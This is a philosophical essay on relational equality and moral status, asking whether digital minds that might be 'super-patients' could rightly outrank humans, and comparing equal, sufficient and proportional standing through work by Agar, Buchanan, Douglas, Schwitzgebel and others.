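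Bengtson and Nielsen defend a mixture of equality and sufficiency, inspired by both the shift and spheric versions. They think married partners must relate as equals, so that neither one's interests always win in joint decisions. Fellow citizens, who mostly never meet, need only treat one another as having sufficient standing. The same is true within a classroom or a workplace. An employer may give orders, but would go too far by requiring an employee to take a daily drug test just to show off that power. This view helps explain why teachers, doctors and managers can have authority over people without wronging them, which relational egalitarians have found hard to explain.

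People who are unequal in one setting may still be equals across society as a whole. A student who defers to a lecturer in the morning might coach the lecturer at tennis in the evening. Bengtson and Nielsen allow that justice might require this wider equality, but don't insist on it. The question matters a great deal for humans beside digital minds. If digital minds were the lecturers, doctors, managers and tennis coaches, each relationship could be acceptable by itself, but a human would spend the whole day deferring to digital minds.

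Bengtson and Nielsen discuss the philosophers Carina Fourie and Costanza Porro, who object to unequal esteem only when it is pervasive enough, for example because low esteem in one area spills over into others. By that standard, humans living among snobbish digital minds could have a complaint even if no single snub was unjust. Nobody would owe them praise for their physics, but they could ask to meet digital minds as equals in at least one important area of life, and politics is the obvious candidate. Bengtson and Nielsen leave open whether the right to vote gives people enough standing in politics or whether they also need some informal influence. They also suggest that, in democratic decisions, enough standing may require the same things as equal standing.

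They take the idea of sufficient standing from Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who used it in 2021 to criticise Frankfurt. Frankfurt complained that people who compare incomes lose sight of what they themselves need, and one could say the same of people who compare ranks. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that if Frankfurt's objections to equal shares are sound, so are parallel objections to equal standing, and we should want only that people have enough standing. But he thinks we should want equal standing in a range of cases, so Frankfurt's objections must fail. He also argues that each objection is unsound on other grounds.

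A sufficientarian might deny the parallel and hold, as Axelsen and Nielsen do, that people should have enough money but equal votes. Frankfurt can't easily give this reply, because he applied his doctrine to respect and rights as well as to money.

### Could a digital mind matter more than a human?

Bengtson and Nielsen count equal moral worth as part of sufficient standing, and they think any plausible theory of justice has to accept it. But they are writing about humans, and a super-patient, a being with higher moral status than a human, would not be our moral equal.

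In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel describes three ways a being might have higher status than humans. It might have far more of what we already think matters, such as happiness, rationality, or the capacity for friendship and creative play. It might have some capacity that we lack and can't conceive of, as sea turtles can't conceive of cryptocurrency. Or it might be impossible to count. A mind that could split into a hundred copies and later merge might deserve more consideration than one person for some purposes, even if there were no fact about how many people it was.

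Having more of a morally relevant capacity does not obviously raise anyone's moral status. Schwitzgebel points out that we don't give extra moral weight to people who feel joy and misery more intensely or who reason better. We seem to think people need only have enough of the capacity. If so, a digital mind could be far above that level and still be only our equal. He suggests that a super-patient would need so much more of the capacity that the difference became one of kind. Alternatively, a being might have the same formal status as a human but deserve greater weight in practice, as when utilitarians put a human before a mouse because the human has richer experiences to lose. A super-beneficiary fits this description well and could get most of the benefits of higher status without having it.

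The philosopher Allen Buchanan has defended the idea that a being needs only enough of certain abilities to have the moral status of a person. He thinks persons are beings who can reason about what to do, hold others to account and answer for themselves. Everyone who can do these things has the same moral status, no matter how well they do them. On this view, making a person cleverer would not raise their moral status.

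Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, argues against this. He uses Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Above a strong threshold, no improvement changes status. Above a weak one, moderate improvements don't change it, but big ones may. Agar compares weak thresholds to a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Intermediate students differ a good deal but are all equally intermediate, and there is still a class above them. Human equality is compatible with either kind of threshold, because the differences between humans might all be moderate.

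Buchanan also asks how anyone could have more protection than persons, who are already inviolable. Agar answers with Jeff McMahan's view that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people would accept sacrificing a few workers at a nuclear power plant to stop the reactor from destroying a town. Perhaps sacrificing a super-patient would be justified only to save a much larger town.

It is harder to say what super-patients would have that we lack, and Agar thinks we should expect this. If higher status depends on a way of reasoning, anyone who fully understood it could reason that way, at least haltingly, and would then have the status. We might see that super-patients gave one another priority but be unable to follow their reasons.

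Agar therefore argues for higher statuses indirectly. We already recognise three levels (rocks, sentient animals and persons), and practical reasoning can improve without limit. He thinks it would be surprising if that vast range contained no further level. He compares his argument to the case for life on other planets, which rests on only one known inhabited planet.

This seems weak support for his conclusion. He counts rocks as having a moral status of zero, which leaves just two levels above zero. Each begins with a new kind of capacity, first feeling and then practical reason, and two such capacities are not much evidence of a third. But the argument does show that Buchanan cannot rule out super-patients merely by pointing out that humans are equal. Douglas is sympathetic to the possibility too, and in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013) he argues that Buchanan's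 reply to these worries fails.

### Where to draw the line

Buchanan's threshold for having the status of a person must be set at some level of the capacity for autonomy. If it is set at, say, level 5, it is hard to see why it should be there and not at 4 or 6. Buchanan and others reply that such a threshold is merely vague, like the line between short people and tall ones.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* rejects this reply. It calls a threshold vague if some cases are clear and others have no determinate answer, and arbitrary if nobody can give a sufficient reason for putting it at one level instead of another. The paper concludes that thresholds for moral status are arbitrary and that we can't do without them. If so, crossing one should make only a moderate difference to a being's status. Any large difference in status between two beings should come mainly from how far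 apart they are.

That conclusion is uncomfortable for people who believe both that all persons are equal and that persons matter far more than animals, because they ignore differences in capacity among persons but rely on such differences to rank persons above animals. The paper finds no principled way to combine these beliefs and gives up the belief that persons are superior. Shelly Kagan, by contrast, thinks all sentient animals have moral status but in different degrees, so that an elephant's interests count for more than a lizard's comparable interests.

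The paper is about animals, but its argument seems to extend to digital minds. If humans rank far above mice because humans are so much more advanced, then digital minds that are as far ahead of humans would rank far above humans. Humans could avoid this conclusion by denying that the size of the gap matters, but then they would need another reason to rank themselves above mice.

Another reason Buchanan gives is that mice can't give or respond to reasons at all, while every person can to some degree, and someone who reasons slowly still qualifies. This may be humans' best argument for equality with digital minds, but it makes the standing of small children and some people with severe cognitive disabilities harder to explain. Schwitzgebel mentions one possible explanation, that they share in full status because they belong to humanity. But humans who relied on belonging to a species could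 hardly object if digital minds did the same.

### What higher status would permit

In the second half of his paper, Agar assumes that super-patients exist and treat humans exactly as humans deserve, and he thinks this would still be bad for us. In a rare emergency, it may be right to sacrifice one person to save a great many, and humans would be better candidates for sacrifice than super-patients. But he worries more about what he calls supreme opportunities, where a sacrifice brings a great benefit instead of preventing a disaster. We allow lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, but we don't allow them on people, however useful the results. Super-patients might be entitled to use us as we use the monkeys, and if they had developed from humans, we could be ideal subjects.

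Agar thinks the humans in the experiment would have no complaint against the super-patients, who would be doing nothing wrong, but could complain about whoever had decided to create them. He also thinks nobody has a duty to create beings whose needs would come before everyone else's, and that we should avoid the risk of creating them.

Agar's argument depends on why persons are exempt from such experiments today. One explanation is that they are capable of practical reason. They would still have this capacity if a super-patient arrived, so they would remain exempt. The other explanation is that persons have the highest status, which would no longer be true once a super-patient existed. Agar prefers this second explanation because we generally let lower beings serve higher ones, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or use monkeys in medical research. But carrots and monkeys aren't persons, so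 using them this way fits both explanations. His examples therefore give no reason to think humans would lose their protection.

Douglas also disputes Agar's claim that humans would be worse off overall. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), he points out that monkeys do badly partly because people mistreat them. Agar's super-patients never mistreat anyone, so we should compare them with people who treat monkeys only in justified ways. Monkeys might do quite well among such people, depending on how much compensation morality requires.

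An income 80 times today's average would do little to compensate humans who could be called in at any time for a fatal experiment. They wouldn't have secure lives, and a sufficientarian could say that they did not have enough.

Douglas thinks even uncompensated harm might be outweighed. He imagines a world with all the present animals but no people, and a godlike observer who can add people. Adding them would make life worse for the animals, but it isn't clear that the observer should refuse, since many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives. Humans who became super-patients could also benefit. In the 2013 paper he adds that super-patients might make ordinary humans less immune to permissible harm without making the distribution of immunity across all beings worse. These arguments may justify creating super-patients, but they leave open what standing the remaining humans should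 then have.

### Humans where the animals stand

People have treated some animals as gods and others as vermin. In *Relational equality and the status of animals*, Magaña and Cass ask whether such differences in rank can be unjust in the way that caste is. They discuss three reasons to think these differences can't be, and Magaña (2025) concludes that some hierarchies between humans and animals may be unjust.

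One reason is that relating as equals may require each party to treat the other as an equal, which a calf can't do. Magaña and Cass reply that a society's institutions also give individuals a status, whether or not those individuals can reciprocate. This status has three elements: the rights and opportunities a citizen has, the attitude the state expresses towards citizens in granting them, and whether everybody knows what that attitude is. If a state gave some people the vote out of pity, it would not be treating them as equals, and it would be more insulting if everyone knew why. Animals can have a status in this sense too. Spain, for example, recently strengthened its legal protection for some animals.

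Humans would be much better than calves at reciprocating. They could keep agreements with digital minds, answer their questions and respect their rights. But some forms of give and take, such as following the reasoning behind a digital court's judgment, might be possible only for digital minds. On Magaña and Cass's view, humans would still fall within the scope of justice, because the digital minds' laws would still give them a rank.

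Another reason is that animals don't understand rank, so it can't hurt their sense of their own worth. Magaña and Cass grant this for the sake of argument but reply that low rank can harm a being in other ways, since those in charge find it easier to disregard an inferior's interests. They also think a hierarchy can wrong someone without damaging their self-respect. Otherwise, India's caste system would not wrong Dalit children, who belong to its lowest group, until they had developed a robust sense of self-respect. Magaña and Cass hold that relational justice applies whenever institutions coerce a sentient agent or profoundly influence it.

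Humans would know that they ranked below digital minds, so this problem does not arise for them. When the farmer's dog sleeps indoors, a cow doesn't know that this is because people care more about dogs. A human would notice that a hospital treated digital minds first, and could be humiliated by it. If Agar is right, though, humans might know that they ranked lower but not be able to understand the justification. That could be worse than the animals' position, because a human could spend a lifetime wondering whether the justification was any good.

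The remaining reason is that humans and animals may not be moral equals, and relational equality may depend on moral equality. Magaña and Cass are less sure of their answer to this one. Some animal ethicists believe that animals are our moral equals, and other philosophers argue that relational equality does not depend on moral equality. Magaña and Cass suggest that even if both groups are wrong, we may still have to give animals a social status in proportion to their moral status. Each of these answers would put humans in a different position if digital minds were super-patients.

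### Equal, sufficient or proportional standing

| What justice requires | For a dog living under humans | For a human living under super-patients |
|---|---|---|
| Equal standing | As much power and authority as its owner | A place among equals |
| Sufficient standing | Treatment that never falls below some minimum | Treatment as a person, though perhaps not as an equal |
| Standing in proportion to moral status | A rank below humans, but perhaps well above its present one | A rank above dogs and below super-patients |

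Humans would presumably prefer the first row. Han van Wietmarschen observes that relational egalitarians often appeal to the moral equality of persons to explain what equal relations require. On that approach, super-patients might not owe humans equal standing. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2023) offer a way to avoid this conclusion in *Relational egalitarianism and moral unequals*. Some egalitarians, including O'Neill, think that living as equals is valuable in itself, whether or not it improves anyone's life. If so, it would be odd for that value to vanish as soon as one party had slightly higher moral status. Equal relations between moral unequals might be less valuable than those between moral equals, but they would still have some value.

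This argument seems to prove too much, because it also gives us a reason to give a two-year-old an equal say about bedtime. An egalitarian can answer that the reason exists but that the child's need for sleep outweighs it. Adult humans don't need anyone to manage their sleep, so the argument is more persuasive when applied to them than to toddlers or dogs. It will not persuade Crisp, who sees no point in an ideal that makes no difference to anyone's life. Even if we accept the argument, the value of equality might not outweigh whatever super-patients could gain from a higher rank.

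Some relational egalitarians could draw the opposite conclusion. If moral equals should relate as equals to honour their actual moral status, perhaps moral unequals should relate as unequals for the same reason. In *Animals and Relational Egalitarianism(s)*, Bengtson (2022) distinguishes four accounts of relational egalitarianism and finds that they have different implications for humans and animals. On an account that requires unequal relations between moral unequals, super-patients would commit an injustice by treating humans as equals, even if everyone were happier that way.

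That is hard to believe, and it seems to confuse moral status with authority. An adult with a severe cognitive disability may be the moral equal of a guardian who has legal authority over their affairs. The guardian has this authority because the adult needs help with decisions, not because the guardian matters more. Similarly, a super-patient might matter ten times as much as a human but have no better judgement about how to run a town. Its higher status could be a reason to rescue it first from a fire, but it isn't clear why it should also have more votes.

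Sufficient standing avoids some of these difficulties, but Bengtson and Nielsen's version would need to change. It requires everyone to accept that other people's lives matter as much as their own, and a super-patient who accepted this about humans would be mistaken. Their other requirement could stay, because a human would remain a person with dignity, able to give reasons and answer for their actions, however many greater beings there were. On this revised view, super-patients could outrank humans but could not own them, experiment on them or ignore what they said about their own lives. This fits the explanation that persons are exempt from lethal experiments because of what they can do, not because they rank highest.

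The threshold would determine how much more than this humans could claim. If enough standing in politics means an equal vote, humans would get equality where they most needed it. But super-patients might reply that enough standing requires an equal vote only among moral equals.

Proportional standing is attractive when we apply it to beings we rank below ourselves. People who are convinced that a pig matters less than a human can still see that it matters a good deal, and that its standing in a factory farm is far lower than its moral status warrants. Proportionality gives them a reason to raise the pig's standing even if they don't accept that pigs and people are equals.

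The same principle would put humans below super-patients. One crude way to apply it would be to weight votes by moral status. If each super-patient mattered ten times as much as a human, then in a town of 900 humans and 100 super-patients, the super-patients would have 1,000 votes to the humans' 900. Proportionality would then require that a tenth of the population be able to outvote everyone else.

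Defenders of proportionality need not apply it so mechanically. They could say that every being should have the rights it can use, and that moral status matters only when interests conflict. Nobody thinks a dog should have a fraction of a vote, because a dog can't use one. Humans can use a vote, a court and a free press, so they would keep all of these, but super-patients would have priority in hospitals and fires. Humans could not object to ranking below super-patients as such, but they could object to ranking much further below than the difference in moral status warranted, for example if super-patients treated them as people now treat pigs.

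Somebody would also have to decide everyone's moral status. Agar thinks we should defer to sincere beings who reason better than we do, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999 recurring equals 1. But a student who doubts the mathematicians can work through a proof, and the mathematicians gain nothing from the answer. On Agar's account, humans couldn't fully understand what made super-patients superior, and the super-patients would be judging in their own favour. Humans could reasonably refuse a lower rank on those terms. An animal that could speak might make the same objection to us, since it can't check our reasons for ranking it below ourselves, and we benefit from the ranking.
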